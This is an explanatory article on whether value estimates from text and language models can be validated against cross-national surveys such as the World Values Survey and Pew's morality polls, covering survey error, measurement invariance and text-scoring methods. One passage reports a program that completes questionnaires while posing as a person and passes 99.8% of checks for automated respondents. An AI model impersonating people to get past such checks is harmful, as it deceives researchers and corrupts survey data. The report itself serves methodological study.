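# Can value estimates derived from text be validated against cross-national surveys?

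## What is being compared: estimates from text and answers to surveys

Social scientists usually find out what a society considers right or wrong by interviewing a sample of its people. The best-known programme is the World Values Survey (WVS), a series of national surveys that began in 1981. In recent years researchers have also tried to get this information from text. Some compute it from books, newspapers or online posts. Others put questions about a country to a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Both methods produce a value estimate, which is a number or a distribution of answers meant to represent how a population judges an issue or ranks a value. Text is cheaper and more plentiful than interviews and goes back centuries, so it matters whether estimates from text agree with survey results.

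### Divorce in the Netherlands and Egypt

WVS interviewers ask people to rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, lists the Dutch answers from 2022. Of the 1,919 people who gave a number, 905 chose 10, and the average is 8.2. The Egyptian answers from 2018, in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), come from 1,191 people and average 5.0. Both averages are unweighted, meaning they are not adjusted to make the sample match the population. On a scale from −1 to 1, the averages become 0.60 for the Netherlands and −0.11 for Egypt.

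Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, derived scores from OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 to compare with survey answers. For each country they wrote pairs of sentences, such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never". A language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, given the text before it. Ramezani and Xu took the probability of the last piece of each sentence and computed the logarithm of the ratio between the approving sentence and the condemning one. If those probabilities are 0.04 and 0.02, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If they are swapped, it is −0.69. They did the same with four more pairs of phrases, such as "right" and "wrong", averaged the five scores, and rescaled the results to run from −1 to 1. They could then compare the model's scores with the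 survey's across 55 countries and 19 topics.

The two figures have the same range but little else in common. Zero on the survey scale is the midpoint between "never" and "always", while zero on the model's scale means that the approving and condemning endings are, on average, equally probable. A model could therefore rank the Netherlands above Egypt, as the survey does, and still give both countries scores far from what Dutch and Egyptian respondents answered.

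Ramezani and Xu's score is a model estimate, a value estimate that researchers compute from the outputs or internal probabilities of a language model. A corpus estimate is computed from a corpus, a collection of texts that people wrote, without using a language model to represent the population. Counting words is the simplest way to make one. The psychologists Mohammad Atari and Jonathan Haidt, in UK WVS's *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, point to a dictionary of morally loaded words that researchers can apply to texts hundreds or thousands of years old. The distinction matters for tracing errors, because errors in a corpus estimate come from the choice of texts or the scoring, while errors in a model estimate can also come from the model's training or the wording of the question.

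An average also doesn't show how answers are distributed. King's College London's *Social attitudes in the UK and beyond* sorts answers to the same kind of question into "justifiable" (8 to 10), "maybe justifiable" (4 to 7) and "not justifiable" (1 to 3). On that coding, 68% of the Dutch who answered find divorce justifiable, compared with 17% of the Egyptians. Only 28% of the Egyptians find it not justifiable, and more than half chose 4 to 7. An estimate that showed Egyptians split between firm supporters and firm opponents of divorce could match their average of 5.0 exactly and still be badly wrong about the distribution of their answers.

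### Values, attitudes and moral norms

In this literature, the word "values" can refer to values in the strict sense, attitudes or moral norms. A value in the strict sense is a broad and lasting priority, such as autonomy or tradition, that bears on many decisions. An attitude is a judgement of one particular thing, such as divorce. The European Values Study, the sister project of the WVS, treats values as more settled than attitudes in its conference announcement *Navigating values under pressure*. It asks how far values constrain the attitudes that guide people's short-term preferences and actions. A moral norm is a rule about right and wrong that members of a community share and expect one another to follow.

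The opening case mixes these meanings. Respondents in Egypt reported their own attitudes. Ramezani and Xu treat the national average of those attitudes as the country's moral norm. This is a common shortcut, but a person who has no objection to divorce may know that the neighbours do. Their test sentence reads more like a statement of the local rule than anyone's opinion. They also tried a version that began "People in [Country] believe", which did not improve the results.

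One of the two theories of values and morality that recur in this field is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's. It distinguishes ten basic personal values, including self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, security, conformity and tradition, and arranges them in a circle so that neighbouring values go together and opposite ones conflict. Mentser and Sagiv (2025), in *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce*, linked such values to attitudes towards divorce. Using data on more than 100,000 people from over 55 countries, they found that divorce was more justifiable to people who cared about self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, and in nations that emphasise autonomy.

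Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop, holds that moral judgement rests on several distinct intuitions, called foundations: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The theory's current questionnaire has 36 statements, six for each foundation, and respondents rate on a five-point scale how well each one describes them. In a study of 25 countries, Atari, Haidt and their colleagues found that people in Western, rich and democratic countries endorsed purity and loyalty least. The British team of the WVS has added the questionnaire to its own survey.

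### The surveys

The WVS and the European Values Study are separate organisations that share core questions and pool their data. For 2017 to 2022, the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* reports 102 surveys with more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, or about 1,500 people per survey. The combined file from 1981 onwards holds 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories. According to IHSN, the WVS must cover all residents aged 18 to 85, whether or not they are citizens.

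Surveys come in waves that each take several years. The seventh WVS wave closed with a final update in April 2024, by which time the eighth had begun in Canada and Thailand. The eighth wave runs from 2024 to 2026 and aims to cover more than 80 countries, according to World Values Survey (2025). The European Values Study started fieldwork for its sixth wave in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026*. "The most recent survey" of a country may therefore be several years old, and two countries in the same wave may have been surveyed four or five years apart, as the Netherlands and Egypt were here. Comparison over decades depends on repeated questions, and about 60% of the WVS questionnaire, some 150 items, was to return in the eighth wave, according to the call for new questions in IPSA's *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*.

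Researchers who work with text use the justifiability items more than any other part of the WVS. The interviewer reads out a list of actions and asks whether each can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between", according to the 1990s wording reproduced in Equaldex's *Justifiability of homosexuality*. The seventh wave lists 19 actions, from divorce, abortion and euthanasia to political violence and a man beating his wife. Only the two ends of the scale are labelled, so a 5 may mean "sometimes", "I am torn" or "I would rather not say". Answers can change a lot over time. King's College London puts the share of people in Britain who find divorce justifiable at 18% in 1981 and 64% in 2022.

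Other surveys cover the same subjects with different questions and answer options, so a value estimate that fits one survey may not fit another. In 2013 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 40 countries about eight topics as part of its Global Attitudes surveys, and offered three answers: morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or not a moral issue. The WVS scale has no equivalent of the third answer. Ramezani and Xu convert the Pew answers to numbers between −1 and 1, which gives a person who thinks divorce is not a moral issue the same middle score as an undecided WVS respondent. The International Social Survey Programme covers a different theme each year, and its questions on sexual morality have worded answers ranging from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". The European Social Survey, which has run every two years since 2002, includes a short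 version of Schwartz's questionnaire, in which respondents say how much a described person is like them.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Many studies compare positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map rather than answers to single questions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew the map from WVS data. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects the importance of religion. Its horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values, which the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains as how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin.

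The map is based on ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, willingness to sign petitions, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality, the justifiability of abortion, national pride, an index of post-materialism (roughly, a preference for freedom and participation over order and economic security), and an index of autonomy, which draws on the qualities people want children to learn. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) describes the calculation. Analysts standardise each person's answers and apply principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of answers along which people differ most. They rotate the first two components to make them easier to interpret, then rescale and shift the scores (the horizontal coordinate is 1.81 times the component score plus 0.38). A country's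 position is the weighted average of its respondents' positions.

The two components account for 39% of the variation between individuals. They account for more than 70% of the variation between countries, according to WVS text reproduced by KTH, a university in Stockholm. The map therefore describes countries fairly well but individuals rather poorly. Averaging the answers within each country cancels out much of the difference between individuals, and the differences that remain between countries follow the two axes more closely.

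Many countries have drifted towards the secular and self-expressive corner of the map since the early 1980s, but their positions relative to one another have changed little. The map has a further drawback as a test of value estimates, because a country's two coordinates don't determine its answers on the ten indicators. Divorce is not one of those indicators, although *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) lists rejecting it as a mark of a traditional society. A model could therefore place Egypt correctly on the map and still be wrong about what Egyptians think of divorce.

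### The survey as a criterion

Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure agrees with an accepted outside measure of the same thing. For example, psychologists test a short depression questionnaire by comparing its results with clinicians' diagnoses. Here, the value estimate from text is the measure being tested, and the survey is the accepted measure.

The outside measure is needed because estimates from text can seem valid when they are checked only against text. Devereaux (2026), in *Success Without Measure*, calls this problem endogenous validation, in which the operations that turn texts into scores also determine what counts as evidence in judging the scores. Suppose a program rates newspaper articles for hostility to divorce, and human readers of the same articles agree with its ratings. Their agreement is evidence that the program rates the articles well, but it provides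 no information about people who don't write for newspapers.

Surveys are independent of the text, but they are imperfect measures of values because their samples and translations have flaws. Even a perfect survey would record only what people tell an interviewer about an abstract question. In *Measuring the Machine*, a thesis that builds a test for language models out of WVS questions, Johnson (2026) starts from the view that instruments help to constitute what they measure. Stated attitudes can also differ from behaviour. In *Aceptación del divorcio en el mundo*, Rojas López (2026) analysed the answers of 84,337 people in 63 countries and territories and found that divorce was more acceptable in richer, more gender-equal and less religious countries, whereas the actual divorce rate made only a limited difference. He also cites evidence that some Muslim countries have divorce rates above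 the world average despite restrictive conditions. An estimate from court reports and advice columns might disagree with the WVS because it closely follows the practice of divorce. Agreement with a survey is evidence about stated attitudes, so a researcher studying behaviour needs a different criterion.

### Claims about texts, about discourse and about populations

The evidence needed to validate an estimate depends on what its makers claim it measures. Thierry Poibeau makes this point about historical language models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen year. One such model, TypewriterLM, introduced in *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026), was trained only on English text from before 1913. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Poibeau argues that these models represent the structure of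 surviving archives, which literacy, genre and preservation have biased, and do not simulate past minds or populations. He proposes a "validity ladder" that separates textual, discursive and population-level claims.

Claims about attitudes to divorce in England around 1900 can be textual, discursive or population-level. A textual claim would be that the surviving books and newspapers mostly treat divorce as a disgrace, which a historian can test with more texts from the same archive. A discursive claim would be about public debate, for example that a respectable author could not defend divorce without apology. To support it, a historian has to know who was addressing whom and what editors refused to print. A population-level claim would be that most English adults thought divorce was wrong. No amount of published text can settle this claim alone, because it includes people who never published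 anything.

A language model's success at imitating the writing of a period does not show that it can represent the period's population. *Chronologic* (2026) tests language models with 866 questions drawn from 187 sources. Most of the questions are about how someone in a given setting between 1831 and 1930 would have written. When one model, GPT-5.4, was given the right questions with the wrong social and historical setting, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, so it was making real use of context. This is respectable evidence about written discourse. But *Chronologic* also warns that published writing disproportionately reflects elite experience, and that a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need another kind of test, "very difficult indeed to construct". *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) also cautions against treating a historical model as a person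 sampled from a past population.

The ladder also applies to an ordinary model that answers questions about Egypt today, since it too learned from text, but for Egypt in 2018 there are 1,191 survey answers to compare it with. Only a population-level claim can be compared directly with those answers, because only that kind of claim is about the people the survey samples. If a corpus estimate from the Egyptian press were −0.6 and the survey value were −0.11, the estimate would fail as a claim about Egyptians, though it might still describe the press correctly.

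The WVS offers no such check for the years before 1981. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) concludes that estimates for those years must be compared with the surviving historical record, despite its gaps and biases. A researcher can also test a method on the decades that surveys cover and assume that it works as well on earlier ones. That assumption gets weaker the further back one goes, because the share of the population that could write and publish was changing.

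## How accurate and comparable the surveys themselves are

When a value estimate disagrees with a survey, a researcher still has to work out which is wrong. Surveys miss some people, and some respondents misunderstand the question or give an answer they don't believe. A larger sample reduces random error, but not the errors that push a whole country's average in one direction, which matter most for comparisons between countries.

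### Sampling and nonresponse

With a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so 95% of such samples would land within 3.1 points of the true figure. National surveys are usually somewhat less precise because interviewers save travel by visiting several households in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble one another. The design effect is the factor by which a survey's design increases the variance of its results. Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* (2019), which documents the polling company's World Poll, gives design effects of 1.06 for Armenia in 2006 and 1.61 for Albania in early 2007. At 1.61, Albania's 981 interviews gave about as much precision as 610 from a simple random sample. The loss of precision can be much larger. Pew Research Center's *Worldwide, Many See Belief in God as Essential to Morality* (2014)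 lists a margin of 7.7 points for 1,000 interviews in Turkey, roughly what 160 independent interviews would give.

These margins do not account for people the survey could not reach. Pew's 2013 sample in Pakistan excluded about 18% of the population, largely for security reasons, and its Indonesian sample excluded 12%. If the missing 18% differed from other Pakistanis by 20 points on some question, the national figure would be off by 3.6 points, however many people Pew interviewed elsewhere. Refusals cause the same kind of error, but its size is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the people who refused would have answered.

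People who agree to an interview can still skip a question or reject the options. In Pew Research Center's *What's morally acceptable?*, 49% of Americans called abortion morally unacceptable, 17% called it acceptable and 23% said it was not a moral issue. The remaining 11% gave some other answer or none. The Philippine news site Rappler reported that some respondents in the same survey volunteered that it "depends on the situation".

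Analysts can introduce further errors when they handle missing answers. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) compared several small language models with the WVS in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* They replaced "don't know", "no answer" and "not asked" with zero before averaging, so that missing answers would not influence the result. But the scale starts at 1, so each zero lowers the average. If a tenth of a sample declined to rate divorce and the rest averaged 5.0, the country's score would fall to 4.5. A country where the question was not asked would score 0, which is lower than the 1 that means "never justifiable".

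### The size and languages of Pew's 2013 morality survey

Ramezani and Xu, like Mohammadi and colleagues, write that 100 people in each country took part in Pew's 2013 morality survey and that the questions were in English. Pew's documents contradict both claims.

Pew Research Center's *Spring 2013 Survey* (2013) reports 37,653 respondents in 39 countries. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) notes that Pew interviewed people in India, the fortieth country, in the winter of 2013–14. The 2,464 Indian respondents bring the total to 40,117, or about 1,000 per country. Interviewers used Arabic in Egypt and seven languages in Uganda. In the Philippines, 804 people answered the morality questions in Tagalog, Cebuano, Ilonggo, Ilocano or Bicolano.

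The mistake did not necessarily affect the averages in either paper, since both teams calculated them from Pew's data, but it could lead readers to attribute large disagreements with a model to flaws in the survey. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, and an English-only survey in Egypt or Indonesia would have reached mainly the well educated. The real margins were mostly between 3.5 and 5 points, so the survey accounts for less of the disagreement than the description implies.

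### Interview mode and translation

People may answer differently in person, by phone or on a form they fill in alone. For *From Telephone to the Web* (2015), Pew researchers randomly assigned Americans to answer the same 60 questions by phone or online. The results differed by 5.5 percentage points on average, and by as much as 18.

Pew Research Center used different interview modes in different countries when it repeated the morality survey in 2025, which complicates comparisons. It phoned people in 13 countries, nearly all of them rich, and interviewed people at home in ten, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. Australians and Americans answered as members of survey panels. A difference between Sweden and Nigeria may therefore be partly due to the difference between phone calls and home visits. Mode can also distort trends. Greeks, Italians and Poles answered face to face in 2013 and by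 phone in 2025, so an apparent change of a few points in those countries may not be a change in values. In Kenya, where interviews were face to face both times, the share of people who called divorce morally wrong fell from 59% to 30%, a drop too large to be plausibly explained by mode or sampling error.

A translation error can invalidate a survey result. In March 2014, Pew published results on whether people must believe in God to be moral. TheBlaze's *The one thing essential to living a moral life* (2014) cited China, at 14%, as a country where few people think so. Two months later, Pew withdrew the Chinese result because the questionnaire had mistranslated the item. The figure had looked plausible for an officially atheist country, so a language model that estimated 14% would have seemed accurate. Most translation errors are probably subtler. *How Harmful Are Survey Translations?*, a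 study of Schwartz's value questionnaire, suggests that translation problems may be especially marked for attitudes and values, because these are harder to express equivalently in different languages.

### Response styles, comparisons and fear

Some people choose the ends of a rating scale whatever the question, while others stay near the middle. Chen, Lee and Stevenson measured this in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (1995), using high-school students' answers on 57 seven-point scales. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than North Americans did, and students in the United States chose the extremes most often. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaire correct for these habits by subtracting each person's average across all items from their score for each value. This correction suits the WVS justifiability items less well, because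 a person who gives low ratings to all 19 actions may have a habit of choosing low numbers or may disapprove of them all.

Respondents also judge themselves against the people around them. Someone in a very traditional village may report being only moderately traditional because their neighbours are more so. Heine, Lehman and colleagues found in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002) that experts agreed East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but ordinary rating scales failed to show this. The measured difference grew when the researchers told respondents whom to compare themselves with. This problem seems to affect self-descriptions, such as those in the moral foundations questionnaire, more than a question about whether divorce is justifiable.

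Some respondents hide their opinions, and researchers can estimate how many with a list experiment. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the two average counts gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual having to reveal an opinion on it. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson used this technique in the United States for *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment Are Substantially Underestimated* (2013). Their respondents were 67% more likely to disapprove of an openly gay manager than people who answered a direct question. In a country where tolerance is disreputable, respondents may instead hide tolerant views, and direct questions would then make that country and the United States look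 further apart than they are.

Fear of the authorities sometimes distorts answers less than one might expect. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 to estimate support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, less than ten points below the figure from direct questions. That result concerns one politician at one moment, and is weak evidence of how Russians would answer questions about homosexuality.

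Survey teams do not ask every question in every country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used WVS data from 40 countries and found that the missing items were mostly politically or morally sensitive, in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. They had to calculate the positions of nine of the 40 countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map with at least one component missing. A researcher who keeps only countries with complete data will therefore lose many of the societies whose values are hardest to estimate by other means.

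### The dispute over measurement invariance

Many of these problems raise the same question, which is whether an answer of 5 in Egypt means what a 5 means in the Netherlands. Survey methodologists call the required condition measurement invariance: a question measures the same thing on the same scale in every country or year. They usually test it for groups of questions that are supposed to reflect one underlying value, with a model in which

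answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error.

A question's loading is how much the answer changes when the value changes by one unit. Its intercept is the answer the model predicts for someone who scores zero on the value. Configural invariance, the weakest form, requires only that the same questions group together in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Under this approach, only scalar invariance justifies comparing national averages. If Egyptians and Dutch people with the same underlying view of personal freedom gave systematically different answers about divorce, the intercepts would differ, and part of the gap between the two averages would not reflect a difference in values.

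The indices researchers build from the WVS have done badly on these tests. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map exist as consistent orientations in people's answers. The value scores did not seem very comparable outside a small group of advanced post-industrial democracies. But they tested only four of the ten cultural zones into which Welzel divides the world, and three of those four were represented by a single country each, as Sokolov (2018) points out in *The Index of Emancipative Values*.

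Sokolov used surveys of 99 countries between 1995 and 2014 to run a broader test of Welzel's newer index of emancipative values. The index combines twelve items in four groups: autonomy, choice, equality between men and women, and people's voice in public decisions. It failed even the configural test. In every cultural zone, at least one item had a loading that was statistically insignificant, very low or negative. The exception was the "choice" group, which covers divorce, abortion and homosexuality. It was comparable across all the WVS countries when Sokolov tested it with a method that tolerates small differences in loadings and intercepts.

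Welzel and Inglehart had already rejected the premise of such tests. They argue that the indices describe societies, so the answers need not form a coherent pattern within each person. They attribute the much stronger correlations at the country level to averaging, which removes individual error. In a reply that Rudnev published on his website (*Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, 2016), Welzel complains that scholars who insist on internal coherence discard measures with strong "external linkages", meaning correlations with the things they ought to predict.

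Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, add a mathematical argument. If a country's average on a 1-to-10 item is 5.5, the standard deviation can be as high as 4.5, because half the respondents could answer 1 and the other half 10. If the average is 1.5, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 2.1. When most answers are near one end of the scale, they have little room to vary together, so the correlations between items can weaken even when everybody understands the questions in the same way. On this view, a failed invariance test often reflects only a large difference between national averages.

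Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, responded to the 2021 version of that paper. They note that existing statistical models for ordered answer categories can handle answers near the end of a scale. They also object that external linkages can't replace a test of comparability because the linkages themselves depend on comparability. If people in rich countries gave answers one point higher for some reason unrelated to their values, the index would correlate more strongly with wealth, and the bias would look like evidence of validity. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, stood by their position and offered a proof that unequal averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

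Researchers still disagree about invariance, but some recent work treats it as less of an absolute requirement. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, calls it valuable but not strictly necessary for comparing countries. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, consider it rarely appropriate for research that compares societies. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison but questions Kusano and colleagues' alternative, which relies on correlations with outside indices. Lomazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, traced failures of invariance in questions about solidarity to real differences between countries, such as the number of immigrants arriving and whom people think of as "Europeans", a pattern that the calculations alone would not produce.

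Welzel's mathematical point is sound, but it shows only that a comparable index can fail the test, not that any particular index is comparable. Sokolov's exception is the most useful result in the dispute for checking estimates from text, because it covers divorce, abortion and homosexuality. These are among the topics that text researchers use most, and the evidence for comparability is strongest for them. The Inglehart–Welzel map is a much less secure standard for judging a model, for example when the model misplaces Nigeria.

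### How noise limits agreement

Even a perfect estimate cannot correlate perfectly with a noisy survey. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences, so 1 means no noise and 0 means nothing else. If the errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

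Unreliable measurement lowers the correlation a researcher observes, which psychologists call attenuation. Suppose the true correlation between a value estimate and a population's attitudes is 0.9, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.67, which is 0.9 times the square root of 0.8 × 0.7. With those reliabilities, even a true correlation of 1 would appear as about 0.75.

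Sampling noise alone rarely makes a survey that unreliable for comparing countries. If individual answers on a 10-point item have a standard deviation of 3, the average of 1,000 responses has a standard error of 3 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.095. If the true national averages have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is plausible for a divisive topic such as divorce, the survey's reliability is above 0.99. A low correlation across countries between text-based estimates and survey averages on such a topic therefore needs another explanation, such as a poor value estimate or one of the systematic errors described above.

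Change over time is harder to measure because it is small and both surveys add noise. The standard error of the difference between two waves is about 0.13, so the 95% margin is about 0.26, which is larger than a shift of 0.2 on the 10-point scale. Reducing the margin to 0.2 would take about 1,730 respondents per wave, and more if the design effect were above 1. If the true changes in different countries had a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability of the measured changes would be about 0.83. Even a method that estimated every country's true change perfectly would then correlate with the survey record at only 0.91.

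Daryani and colleagues tested how reliably WVS data show a country's path across the Inglehart–Welzel map. They resampled the respondents in each survey 2,000 times and recalculated the path each time to see whether its shape stayed the same. Ten of the 40 countries moved in a clear direction, six reversed course and four barely moved. The other 20, including Egypt, China and the United States, were ambiguous. Vietnam was added to the ambiguous group after a further check, because its path appeared to reverse on the usual indicators but ran almost straight on Welzel's indices. For half the sample, the surveys therefore do not establish what shape of path a value estimate should reproduce.

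### Agreement between surveys

If two surveys disagree about the same value, no estimate can match both. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) encountered this problem in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* while preparing a benchmark for models that interpret images. They wanted to compare the models with the WVS and with the current moral foundations questionnaire, MFQ-2. They had three language models sort 239 WVS items by moral foundation and kept the 88 on which at least two agreed. They then correlated the two surveys' national averages across the 15 countries that appear in both.

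| Moral foundation | Correlation between WVS-based scores and MFQ-2 |
|---|---|
| Authority | 0.89 |
| Loyalty | 0.86 |
| Purity | 0.85 |
| Proportionality | −0.04 |
| Equality | −0.18 |
| Care | −0.52 |

Howard and colleagues dropped the last three foundations from their benchmark. Keeping care would have severely limited the benchmark, because when two surveys correlate at −0.52, an estimate that agrees equally well with both can correlate at no more than 0.49 with either.

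The failures do not prove that either survey measures care badly. The WVS items were not designed to measure moral foundations, and the language models may have sorted some of them wrongly. Countries also differ less on care, equality and proportionality than on the other three foundations, so there is less real variation for the surveys to detect. The MFQ-2 data contain about 240 people per country and no weights to correct for an unrepresentative sample, so noise can easily hide small differences. With 15 countries, a correlation must be above about 0.51 or below about -0.51 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The results for equality and proportionality are compatible with no relationship, while care only just passes the threshold. The three high correlations are much more secure. Even allowing for the small number of countries, the true correlation for authority is probably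 above 0.69.

### The eighth WVS wave and answers written by AI

Surveys also go out of date. In 2026, Howard and colleagues and Daryani and colleagues still used the seventh WVS wave as their latest benchmark, although the eighth had begun. Fieldwork for the seventh ended around 2023. Opinion can change considerably between surveys. In Kenya, an accurate estimate of opinion on divorce for 2025 would have differed from Pew's 2013 figure by 29 points.

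In newer surveys, some answers may come from language models, a risk that hardly existed when the seventh wave began. Zhang, Xu and Alvero, in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), surveyed people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. About a third said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. Westwood, in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), built a program that completes whole questionnaires while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard questions meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents.

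The risk of chatbot-written answers is greatest in online surveys that anyone can join. Respondents can't easily hand the questions to a chatbot when an interviewer is in their home. Panels that select their members at random, like the one Pew used in Australia, keep out people who would sign up with fake identities, although a genuine member could still copy a question into a chatbot. Chatbot-written answers would add noise and also make the survey resemble the models being validated, so agreement between the two would rise even if the models' estimates of the population were no more accurate.

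## Estimating a country's values from its writing

Sampling noise in surveys is small enough that a good text-based estimate of national differences on a topic such as divorce would visibly agree with the survey results. The quality of text-based estimates depends partly on how researchers turn writing into numbers. Some count words from a dictionary of values. Others measure how closely words are associated, or train a program on sentences that people have labelled. All of these methods can correctly identify what a text discusses and still be wrong about what its writer wants or approves of.

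### Counting words from a value dictionary

A value dictionary sorts words into categories such as family, religion and justice. A program counts the words in a text that match a category and divides by the length of the text:

score = number of matching words ÷ number of words in the text

A 200-word blog post with six family words scores 0.03. To get a national figure, researchers can average the scores of each writer's posts and then average across writers, so that a few prolific bloggers don't dominate the result.

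Shen, Wilson and Mihalcea, in *Measuring Personal Values in Cross-Cultural User-Generated Content*, describe several weaknesses of this method. It misses words that nobody thought to list. It also counts a listed word whatever its meaning, so "father" may add to the family score when the writer means a priest. They measured the second problem on texts in which every word is labeled with its sense. Of 1,419 dictionary matches, 115 were unrelated to values, and a program that checked the surrounding words caught 74 of those. But the correction barely changed how documents ranked in most categories, so they left it out of their main analysis.

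Confusing the mention of a value with its endorsement is a more serious problem. Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, compare "I think integrity is important" with "I don't think integrity is important". Each sentence contains one word from the conformity category, so they get the same count. Chen and Ye's own program, which works on Chinese text, reverses the sign when a sentence has an odd number of negation words. This rule handles the pair above, but it doesn't detect sarcasm or a writer quoting somebody else.

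Dictionary scores can even be inversely related to survey results. In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of estimating well-being in different parts of the United States: dictionaries and methods that learn from data. With some dictionaries, places whose tweets scored as happier reported lower well-being in surveys. Well-being is not a value, but a dictionary that can fail between regions of one country is also a risky basis for comparing values between countries such as India and Ireland.

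### Measuring closeness between word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 200 or 300 of them, that a program computes from the words that occur near a given word in a large corpus. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "dog" ends up closer to "hound" than to "banana". Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

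Here a · b is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. For the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), a · b is 4 and each length is √5, so the similarity is 4 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.8. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

One way to use vectors is to average those of all the words in a dictionary category, average those of all the words in a document, and take the cosine similarity of the two averages. A post about a grandmother can then score high on family even if the dictionary omits "grandmother". Shen and colleagues showed people pairs of Reddit posts and asked which better expressed a category. When one post had a high score and the other a middling one, people chose the high-scoring post 81% of the time if the scores came from average vectors and 67% of the time if they came from word counts, compared with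 50% for guessing. Average vectors are therefore better than word counts at finding texts about a theme. But the judges read the same texts that were scored, so this is endogenous validation in Devereaux's sense.

Another method places words on a line between two groups. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Gaps Correlate with Gender Bias in Social Media Word Embeddings*, computed separate vectors from each country's tweets. They averaged the vectors of female words such as "wife" and "mom", did the same for male words, and subtracted the male average from the female one. The result is a direction that runs from male to female. They then scored a theme, such as politics, by how far its words lie along that direction:

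theme score = average, over the theme's words w, of w · (female − male) ÷ length of (female − male)

A positive score means that the theme's words occur in contexts more like those of female words.

Association tests compare four groups of words. Lewis and Lupyan (2018), in *Language use shapes cultural norms*, used one to measure how strongly a language links men with careers and women with family. For each male or female word w, the test computes

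association of w = average cos(w, career words) − average cos(w, family words)

It then subtracts the average association of the female words from that of the male words and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the associations. For English Wikipedia the result is 1.78, a very strong link in the stereotypical direction.

Vectors cannot separate a norm from a fact. Lewis and Lupyan note that "nurse" shares many contexts with "her", and one reason is that most nurses are women. Writing about this fact strengthens the link whether the writer approves of it or deplores it. Vectors are also poor at distinguishing opposites, because words like "moral" and "immoral" occur in much the same contexts. Posts defending and condemning divorce can therefore have nearly the same average vector.

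### Classifiers trained on annotated text

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to texts after training on examples that people have labelled. It can in principle tell "integrity is important" from "integrity is not important" because it can use the whole sentence. To estimate a country's values, researchers would run the classifier on a large sample of the country's writing and calculate the share of sentences that express each value.

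*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) presents the current example of training data, a collection of 74,231 sentences from 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos. The texts are in nine languages (Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish). The 66 annotators had research experience with values and trained on flashcards, and their team leaders met every week to settle difficult cases. Each annotator highlighted passages that express a value and labeled them using a list of 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten. Curators then resolved the disagreements.

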